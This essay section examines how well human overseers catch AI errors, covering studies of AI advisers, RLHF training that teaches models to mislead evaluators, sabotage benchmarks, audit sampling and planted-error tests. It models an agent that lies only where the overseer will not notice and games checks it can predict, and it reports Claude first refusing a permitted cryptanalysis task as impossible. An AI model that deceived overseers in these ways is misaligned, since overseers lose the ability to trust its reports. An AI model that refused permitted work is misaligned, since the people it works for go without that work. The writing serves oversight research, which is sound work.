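In Experiment 4, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, and some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI. Everyone received feedback. The AI won 83% of its conversations and the human advisers won 65%. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, so people seem to start with high trust in an AI and lose it as they see it fail. People who do this follow the non-reductionist rule of believing testimony until they find a reason to doubt it, and without feedback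 they may not find one.

Participants were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, people whose adviser was never right gave nearly equal ratings to the possibility that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). An engineer who discovers four false reports would have the same difficulty telling whether they came from carelessness or concealment, which call for different responses.

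The participants were not paid for accuracy, and their conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average. The adviser was also lying on instruction, whereas an AI that makes an honest mistake may argue for it less skillfully or may leave fewer signs that anything is wrong.

### Do people catch the AI's mistakes when they see its reasons?

An overseer improves on an AI's answers mainly by being right when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,886 questions from nine existing tests covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered the questions. Excluding one test that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini got 69% right and the majority vote of the human raters got 50%. The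 humans were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

The researchers then took questions the AI was least confident about and showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, the raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

Raters improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly (about eight more correct answers out of 46) and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong (about four more out of 76). The second gain was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Most of the improvement came from adopting the AI's correct answers. Raters also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was right, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking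 it.

One of the nine tests, SHADE-Arena, comes from research on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. The human raters got 42% of its questions right, and the AI got 58%. People were good at noticing things that resemble everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage inside routine operations, which are common in payment programs.

These were ordinary members of the public, and many of them faced questions written for specialists. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people who knew more about the work. Their AI system scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve raters with teaching experience first scored the videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores.

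The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the originals, and analyzed 26 that a rater could check against the video. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They disagreed with 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

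How useful these rates are depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 scores are wrong. The raters would object to 22 of those and to 95 correct ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified. Of the 883 scores they accepted, 28 would be wrong. Their approval would therefore lower the chance of an error from 5% to about 3%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

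After seeing the AI's scores, raters revised only 21% of their own when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This isn't necessarily a failure, because they had already scored the video themselves, and the right response to a bad suggestion is usually to keep one's own score. But the final scores alone don't show whether a rater noticed the error. Dong and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the rater and the AI as a sign that an item needs another look. The exact figures are a little uncertain because a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. However, the raters' overall ability to tell good scores from planted ones was nearly the same under four other ways of setting the reference scores.

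### What training for approval does to wrong answers

In all these studies, the errors were either deliberate or a by-product of the AI's limits. Training for human approval might also change which errors a model makes, by favoring those that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for this. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly.

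Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the reading questions, they tried a general reward, based on users' choices between chatbot answers on the public website Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific reward, based on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. They had too few human judgments of programs to do the same for programming, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because they had noticed that human evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests.

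New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which answers came from which stage, and were paid more for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
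|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The programmers put slightly more effort into evaluating the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and its code was clear enough for the evaluator to see which condition it had left out. The trained model's program passed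 only 32.6%, but its code was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator relied on three tests, and the program passed all three. On the reading questions, both versions made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models on a better reward, given only for the correct answer or for passing every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. On programming, the evaluators also became better at knowing when to be confident. This suggests that the approval-based reward caused most of the problem. It also answers the objection that the models had reached their limit and could earn more approval only by misleading people, because they improved when the reward was accurate. But the better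 reward requires somebody to know the right answers or to have a test suite that covers everything that matters, and nobody has either for a million-line payment program.

These models had only seven billion parameters each, and today's are far more capable. The evidence on later models is less direct because it doesn't isolate the effect of approval training. Jones and colleagues compared how their two advisers argued on the same questions. GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of its conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. But when arguing for a falsehood, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, and it never gave up its position. The count of misleading statements is rough, since even human readers often disagreed about which ones qualified. These results suggest that less flattery doesn't by itself make a model's false claims easier to catch.

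Approval training would also tend to reward overstated results whenever the people giving approval see only the write-up. A developer that can measure this exaggeration could try to train against it. But Wen and colleagues could count the errors their evaluators missed only because they already had the answers. A lab's measurements won't include errors that its own graders miss.

### Does fluent text switch off vigilance?

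One proposed explanation for results like these is that AI text is so well written that it doesn't make people suspicious. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) develops this into a hypothesis about epistemic vigilance, the mechanisms that Sperber and colleagues think people use to avoid being misinformed. These mechanisms detect reasons to doubt. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently, helps patiently and has nothing to sell gives few such reasons, and a chatbot can easily do the same. On this view, people notice nothing wrong even though their vigilance is working as it should.

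Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation. They think it does harm even when the answers are accurate, because users stop judging for themselves. They argue in part that language models only continue patterns in text and form no models of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Othello-GPT and larger models. Their claim about users could still be true, but they report no new experiment, and Maynard says that no one has yet tested the hypothesis directly.

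In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants rated fluent fabricated summaries at 6.28 on average and true ones at 5.78, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers added an indicator of how much evidence supported each summary, participants rated the true ones 4.15 points higher than the fabricated ones. However, the researchers had set the indicator to be right every time. The automated version they built was barely better than guessing at telling false answers from true ones.

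All the summaries were fluent, so the experiment can't show that fluency misled people. They may just have known too little about the topics. Older psychological research, which Maynard reviews, supports the narrower point that people find a statement more credible when it is easier to process, sometimes even when they know better.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that vigilance can't be switched off. On this account, readers automatically check every message against what they already know while also weighing its source. Fluency and confidence mislead them because they treat both as evidence. They prefer a confident source until an error shows that its confidence was unjustified. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Telling people to read more carefully might help if vigilance is dormant. But if it is active and relies on cues that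 no longer mean much, careful readers will make the same mistakes, and they need better cues, such as feedback.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit the second account better. In Experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. In the final round, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%, so a fluent explanation did make people more accepting. But the hints gave people no way to tell true answers from false ones. In the early rounds without feedback, hints persuaded 25% of those who disagreed when the hinted answer was true and 32% when it was false. Conversations persuaded 81% and 48% respectively, as mentioned above. If fluent text disabled vigilance, the gap between true and false answers should have been smaller for conversations than for hints, but it was much larger.

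This doesn't isolate the effect of fluent prose either, because a conversation also contains arguments and a chance to ask questions. A better test would present the same claims and arguments in both polished and clumsy wording. Maynard proposes a similar test, in which hesitation and hedging are added to an AI's output to see whether people believe it less.

Wen and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people stop being vigilant. Their programmers ran tests the whole time, and the model's code was less readable after training than before. The programmers missed more errors because their tests didn't cover the ones that remained.

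### Practice, expertise and tools

Experience with AI seems to help people notice its failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean skill at using AI, examined failures in users' conversations. For the least practiced users, 85.6% of the AI's failures were invisible, meaning that nothing in the conversation revealed them, compared with 22.1% for the most practiced. Practiced users push back more and ask for more revisions, which exposes problems. But they also had failures in more of their conversations, 64% compared with 24%. Multiplying the two rates gives an invisible failure in roughly 21% of the least practiced users' conversations and 14% of the most practiced users', a much smaller improvement than the first pair of figures suggests.

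There is little evidence on whether expertise helps. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced," so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable because they trust themselves to notice problems and so look less carefully, but nobody has tested this directly.

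People may also have expertise in the wrong subject. One of Dong and colleagues' videos put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

Of the people in these studies, Wen and colleagues' programmers are the most similar to the engineer with the payment program, but they were students with ten minutes to judge short programs they had never seen before. The engineer has days, knows the old program, and can read the agent's logs and replay last month's payments. None of these studies tested anyone in that position. The team behind Bun's port had such resources and used them to find 19 regressions, but nobody planted errors there in advance, so we can't tell what share of the port's faults they caught.

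Researchers could settle this by hiding known faults in a large piece of an agent's work and asking experienced engineers to review it with their usual tools and a realistic deadline. Half of the engineers could start from the agent's report and half from the code alone, which would show whether a plausible report helps or misleads. The agent's training would also matter. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had useful tests, but the model had been trained with a reward designed to resemble them. If developers train an agent on the same checks that its overseers will later run, its work may pass them all and still be faulty.

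## What does a plausibility test lose when the AI knows more than the overseer?

The people in those studies mostly made the mistake of accepting false claims. Overseers can also reject true ones, and that mistake does more harm as AI systems improve. If the payment agent knew only what the engineer knows, it would rarely have anything true to report that surprised the engineer. An agent that knows more will be right on many questions where the engineer is wrong, and each of those answers will sound wrong to the engineer.

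### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose the engineer and the agent both answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the new program, such as whether refunds on split payments still work. The agent is right with probability p and the engineer with probability q. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the agent is as accurate on the questions the engineer gets wrong as on the rest.

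They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The agent alone is right with probability p(1 − q), and the engineer alone with probability q(1 − p). The agent is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If the agent is right 95% of the time and the engineer 70%, only the agent is right on 285 questions and only the engineer on 35. The agent is therefore right in 285 of 320 disagreements, or 89%. The table keeps the engineer at 70% and varies the agent's accuracy.

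| Agent's accuracy (p) | Only the agent is right | Only the engineer is right | Agent's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 80% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 99% | 297 | 7 | 98% |

As the agent improves, it disagrees with the engineer less often, but it is right in a larger share of those disagreements. An engineer who rejected every answer they disagreed with would be left with their own answers, which are right 70% of the time, and would gain nothing from the agent. Accepting every answer would make them right 95% of the time.

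Plausibility still carries some information here. When the AI and the engineer agree, the answer is right 98% of the time, so an answer that surprises the engineer is less reliable than one that doesn't, though it is much more reliable than the engineer's contrary opinion.

The right value of q depends on the question. If the engineer is right 99% of the time about how the old program handled refunds, the agent is right in only 16% of their disagreements about that, and the engineer should usually keep their own view.

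The engineer's and the agent's errors may also not be independent. Suppose they share misconceptions, so that 40 of the agent's 50 errors, rather than 15, fall on questions the engineer also gets wrong. They then disagree on 270 questions, and the agent is right on 260 of them, or 96%. But looking into every disagreement would expose only 10 of the agent's errors, instead of 35.

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to answer correctly. Suppose there is a chance m that it is trying to mislead the engineer by giving the opposite of the answer it thinks is right. Its chance of giving the right answer becomes p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m, because a misleading agent that is itself mistaken gives the right answer by accident. If m is 5%, the agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5%, and the share of disagreements in which it is right falls from 89% to 80%. If m is 10%, that share is 72%, and if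 m is about 28%, the agent is right in only half of the disagreements. The share falls faster than the accuracy because the engineer is usually right, so most of the agent's lies contradict a correct judgment.

An agent that wanted to be believed would choose its lies more carefully. Suppose that on one question in ten the agent knows the truth and lies only if the engineer already believes the falsehood. These lies never cause a disagreement, so the agent's share stays at 89%, but the answers they agree on are now right only 94% of the time. The engineer should therefore most suspect deception in a surprising claim when a lie could only work by changing the engineer's mind. For example, the agent might claim that the company can safely delete old transaction records that the engineer would otherwise have kept.

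### Physics problems and a broken signature scheme

Recent AI research includes cases where specialists disagreed with an AI and were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics experts and compared AI agents' answers with the experts' own. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of the puzzles. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, all but one of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right, and its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. The exception was a puzzle that no agent solved, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay.

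The same kind of disagreement meant something different when it came from a weaker agent. GLM 5.3 solved 21 of the 50 problems with web access, and on one problem it used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime where the question called for four. Chandra and colleagues say some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. A non-expert who saw surprising answers from both the stronger and the weaker agent couldn't have told which one to take seriously.

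The physicists' case also shows the limits of learning from disagreement. Some experts had used AI tools on their own solutions, so their errors may not have been independent of Astra's. Any error they shared with Astra would have counted as a correct answer.

The second case comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

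HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had not shown whether anyone could. Mythos found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security. That would remove most of its advantage over rival schemes, and its designers withdrew it.

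Someone who knew only about the two years of review would have thought this result much less plausible than the people who had been trying to break the scheme would have. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Leo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working on one, thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing, and a human reached similar results later that week.

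One of the two AI agents that looked into the key idea dismissed it as infeasible before the other got it to work, a mistake that overseers can also make. In a related project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on existing attacks against a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Claude at first refused, saying that improvement was impossible. After a researcher told it several times to look for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

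Somebody chose to publish these successes, so we can't infer from them how often a model's surprising claims are true. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), by a cryptographer who has also received surprising "results" from an unreleased model, warns that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. So p could be far below 95% for surprising research claims.

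The HAWK attack was convincing because its code ran and recovered the key in a few hours from a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires an impossible amount of data. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### How can a novice choose between experts?

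The physicists could settle their disagreements with Astra by redoing the calculation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what someone without that ability, such as a juror, can do when two experts contradict each other. This novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they trust enough to use against an expert. The novice therefore can't apply a plausibility test, as scientists often do when they judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own beliefs.

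The engineer is an expert on the old program but nearly a novice on a million lines of new code, and needs other evidence for questions about the new code. Goldman lists five kinds, and an overseer has some of each.

| Goldman's evidence | What an overseer has for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | As many as the overseer asks for |
| Agreement from other experts | Other models' answers, often from similar training |
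| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Benchmark scores and outside evaluations |
| Interests and biases | The developer's incentives and some facts about training |
| Track records | Earlier claims that somebody has checked |

**Arguments.** Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether its premises are true. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman says that quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. From a language model, such answers are almost no evidence of expertise. The engineer would do better to ask for premises they can verify, such as the claim that a particular refund fails.

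A second expert's agreement supports a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a guru's follower repeats 80% of what the guru says, true or not, the follower's agreement adds nothing. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle can fail, for instance if the follower had good reasons for choosing that guru, because the choice would then be evidence that the guru is reliable. This exception gives little reason to trust agreement between two copies of one model, since neither copy chose the other.

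Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them, which is a problem when the candidate knows more than the examiners. Astra lost marks for correct answers until the experts rechecked their own work, and an examiner with less time would probably have left the marks unchanged.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of nonprofit-funded reports but only 5% of company-funded ones. Overseers know that developers profit when their models' work looks good, so they have reason to discount a developer's praise of its own model. They have more difficulty telling what the model itself is inclined to do. A bias is also harder for a novice to detect when a whole field shares it, and rewards for human approval could have given many models the same bias.

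Track records may be the best source of evidence, according to Goldman, and novices can check them when a claim that only experts can judge today becomes one that anybody can judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and check. Similarly, the HAWK attack became checkable once its code recovered a key. How far such a record supports claims that nobody has checked is a separate problem.

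*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that novices can't settle the experts' dispute themselves, but argues that assessing the experts is also inadequate. An overseer is better placed than a juror, though, who can't investigate a witness's past. The engineer can give the agent a hundred questions with known answers before relying on it.

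### Should an expert's word replace the hearer's reasons?

Even if this evidence shows that the agent is better than the engineer at a certain kind of question, the engineer still has to decide how much their own opinion should count. On the preemption view, an authority's word replaces the hearer's reasons for and against the claim. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the view to Linda Zagzebski, who took inspiration from Joseph Raz. On the total evidence view, the authority's word is one reason among others, though possibly a very strong one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI and defends the total evidence view.

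The main argument for preemption is that deferring only partly lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, an engineer who always follows the agent is right 95% of the time. An engineer who followed their own opinion in a random half of their disagreements with the agent would be right only 82.5% of the time.

Lange objects that authorities make mistakes and may overlook something the user knows. An AI's record of success can make this worse, because users may assume that it has already considered their reasons. People can also become stuck with a bad authority, and Lange thinks this is more likely with AI, which doesn't hesitate or show its reasoning as people do. Finally, someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained answer may understand less than before, like a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing what it was based on.

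Many models now display their reasoning, which weakens the second and third objections but doesn't remove them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning itself encourages people to see the AI as superior and defer to it.

On Lange's own view, the user should defer to an AI with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which somebody has validated the AI.
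- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to preemption than its name suggests, since the user still defers in ordinary cases. A defender of preemption could accept the first two conditions as reasons to doubt that the AI is an authority on the question. The two views differ most clearly on the fourth condition.

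A claim that sounds wrong to the engineer is reason for doubt only if the engineer can trace that impression to something the agent probably didn't know. For example, the company's bank might have changed its refund rules by phone yesterday. A general feeling that large rewrites always break something doesn't count, because the agent has almost certainly learned from many accounts of rewrites that broke things.

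People are bad at knowing when they know better, which is a difficulty for the total evidence view. Suppose the engineer feels sure enough to overrule the agent on 100 questions, and the agent is right on 95 of them. If the engineer is right on 99, overruling the agent gains four correct answers. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. At that error rate, the engineer would be right on 55 and lose 40 correct answers.

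An experienced engineer should do better than that, but overruling the agent helps only if the engineer is right more than 95% of the time on these questions.

As a compromise, Lange suggests giving the AI the reason it may have missed and asking for a new assessment. This is a good idea if the AI judges the reason on its merits. But a sycophantic AI might give in to any objection, and the engineer would take that as confirmation.

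Lange admits that the view is demanding. Few current systems easily qualify as authorities under it, because an authority needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come closest. But Lange argues that users who must look out for exceptions keep their skills, and that the view gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics or politics.

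### Is an AI enough like an expert?

This debate relies on a comparison between AI and human experts, and philosophers disagree about whether the comparison holds. Some argue that laypeople already trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so they should be willing to trust an equally opaque AI. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the idea that doctors and AI are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they think Boisseau's objections don't refute that claim. They add that AI may be a new case of something that is both a scientific instrument and an expert.

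Boisseau is right about blind trust. Two sources can be equally opaque without being equally reliable, and trust in doctors isn't entirely blind, because they are licensed and their colleagues can question them. But none of this prevents an AI from earning authority through the evidence on Goldman's list, so Majszak and Sartori can accept the point about opacity and keep their conclusion.

Whether the agent is more like an instrument or an expert affects the numbers. A thermometer can be wrong but can't mislead anyone on purpose, so the engineer needs only its error rate. If the agent can pursue goals, the engineer also has to estimate m.

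A related dispute concerns how scientists should use AI. Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) attributes to Ortmann the view that established reliability is enough. It objects that when scientists depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result and has to answer for it. It also argues that people should keep checking AI systems until they can confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI.

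*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI alone can't be an expert, because expertise requires understanding. It allows that a person and an AI together can be both an expert and an authority. For the payment program, the pair would be the agent and an engineer who knows what the agent can do and where it fails. The proposal doesn't settle what the pair should believe when they disagree.

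### Reject or check?

When the agent may know more than the engineer, an implausible claim should usually prompt a check. If the agent is honest, an engineer who rejects its answer in all 320 disagreements discards 285 correct answers to avoid 35 errors. An engineer who investigates each disagreement with a check that always finds the truth keeps the 285, catches the 35, and is right on 98.5% of the questions. Suspicion of deception strengthens the case for checking. When m is 28%, the agent and the engineer are equally likely to be right in a disagreement, so rejecting the claim would do no better than accepting it.

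It makes sense for the engineer to reject a claim outright when their own evidence against it is nearly conclusive, as when the agent reports that customers paid before ordering anything. It can also make sense to leave a claim undecided when the answer isn't worth the effort of checking.

The check should be able to expose the overseer's mistakes as well as the AI's. If the physicists had looked for mistakes only in Astra's work, they could have missed their own. It also helps to ask for a result that can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion, as when the HAWK code recovered a key. If the agent reports that the old program has been rounding some refunds incorrectly for years, the engineer can ask for ten affected transactions and calculate the refunds by hand.

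Even if the engineer checked every surprising answer perfectly, 15 errors would remain among the 1,000, all on questions where the engineer and the agent made the same mistake. Lies that fit what the engineer already believed would also remain. The engineer can find these errors and lies only by also checking some answers that sounded right.

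## When do track records and checks on a sample justify trust in unchecked claims?

Nobody has time to check every plausible claim, so the engineer has to check a sample and infer from it how far to trust the rest. A good audit gives grounds for trust that are independent of how plausible the claims seemed, because its result depends on what the checks find.

### From 300 checked claims to the rest

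Suppose the payment agent's report comes with a list of 10,000 specific claims, such as "a refund on a split payment returns the same amount as before." The engineer picks 300 at random, runs each case through both programs, and finds no false claims. If 1% of the claims were false, the chance of finding none in 300 picks would be about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. If more than 1% were false, finding none would be even less likely.

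If a share p of the claims is false, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 checks the limit is 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 claims could still be false.

The 95% describes how often the method works. It is also how sure the engineer should now be that the error rate is below 1%, if they thought every error rate equally likely before the audit. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples, so the table gives exact figures.

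| Claims checked, none false | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An audit that finds a few errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. One false claim among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

All of this holds only if the engineer chooses which claims to check at random. If 100 of the 10,000 claims are false but sound right, an engineer who checks the 300 oddest-looking claims may find no errors, and that result will provide no evidence about the other 9,700.

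The sample must also contain enough claims of the kind the engineer wants to trust. If only ten of the 300 concern refunds, the limit for refunds is 26%, however good the overall figure is. An audit of last month's version of a system is also weaker evidence about this month's. Magnus points out that developers may retrain or adjust a chatbot between two conversations. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer.

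Finally, the agent must not be able to predict which claims the engineer will check. If it could predict the 300, it could be careful only with those, and a fifth of the others could be false without affecting the audit. Training an agent on the same tests that the overseer later runs has a similar effect, even if the agent isn't scheming. The engineer can guard against these problems by drawing the sample after the agent has finished its report, and from cases the agent has never seen. An agent that knows only that some claims will be checked may be more careful with all of them, as feedback made the sources more honest in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

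### Measuring the check with planted errors

The calculation also depends on checkers catching every false claim in the sample. If they catch only half, a clean audit of 300 claims limits the error rate to about 2% instead of 1%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, student programmers accepted 48% of the wrong programs from the model trained to pass simple tests, so the limit from a clean audit by them would be about twice as high as the calculation gives.

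An overseer can estimate how many errors a check misses by planting some errors and counting how many the check finds. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol that uses this method to test AI systems as reviewers of scientific results. This matters to overseers because they may well ask one AI to check another's work.

Lavinda started with a sound set of student results from making adipic acid, a white crystalline solid, out of a liquid called cyclohexene. She then made five faulty versions, each meant to contain one error. One gave the volume of cyclohexene as 2.75 liters instead of 2.75 milliliters, for example, and another reported more product than the ingredients could yield. In July 2026, she gave each version to the free ChatGPT website in a fresh conversation, in three steps:

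- She asked for the yield and a brief evaluation, without hinting at a problem.
- She wrote that a teaching assistant had looked at the results and thought something was wrong.
- She asked for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.

ChatGPT found three of the five errors at the first step and all five at the second and third. It first missed the error involving liters and the version with too little hydrogen peroxide to produce the reported amount of product.

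The liters case shows how an error can go unnoticed in a plausible report. ChatGPT took the figure literally, concluded that the peroxide ran out first, calculated a yield of 51.2%, and praised the product's purity. When prompted, it noticed the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%. With the right unit, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5%. An overseer who counted only detected errors would have scored that answer as a success.

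The sound version is just as important to the test, because a reviewer that objected to everything would find every planted error. ChatGPT calculated the yield in the sound version correctly throughout, but after the hint it raised speculative doubts, including that the melting point was "almost too good." All six of its replies to the hint began by saying that the teaching assistant was or might be right.

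This was a small pilot with 18 responses and one run per version, and Lavinda scored them all herself, knowing which was which. Even the perfect score of five out of five is compatible with missing 45% of such errors. The second step combined an appeal to authority with a request to look again, so the pilot can't show which of them helped. Lavinda cites a much larger medical study in which Omar and colleagues inserted one invented detail into each patient description. When the prompt gave no warning, the six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of outputs.

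Testing a check with planted errors probably makes it look better than it is. People plant only the errors they think of, and the agent may make errors that nobody would think to plant, especially if training has already removed those that reviewers notice. A check that finds every planted error may therefore still miss the agent's own, although one that misses planted errors is certainly inadequate.

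### Where the overseer's knowledge runs out

People rarely check a random sample of a chatbot's claims when they decide whether to trust it. They more often use calibration, one of the methods Magnus lists, and test the chatbot on questions they can already answer. Calibration works for an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source were reliable only on the questions the user could already answer. Magnus argues that users can't assume a chatbot's reliability extends beyond those questions.

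Magnus's evidence comes from asking ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked about it directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed subject, and then how the thesis was connected to it, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs, which were often terrible. Its answer about inductive risk could be pretty good, so a user who knew that subject and tested ChatGPT on it would have gone on to believe the errors about the thesis.

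The objection can be taken further than Magnus takes it. A language model learns most about subjects that people have written a lot about, and users are also most likely to know those subjects. The model and the user will therefore tend to know little about the same obscure subjects. The payment agent and the engineer have probably both read plenty about currency rounding, but neither may know much about an undocumented rule that one bank applies to refunds.

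The best reply is that the fault lies in how the user chooses the questions. Calibration tests the source only on claims the user could already judge. A random audit samples from all the claims, including those the engineer has no opinion about, and checks them by other means, such as replaying payments or asking the bank. If the agent is unreliable on claims the engineer can't judge, some of its errors will be in the sample. The thesis example also suggests testing the agent under the conditions in which it will make its claims, since earlier questions in the conversation led ChatGPT to answer wrongly.

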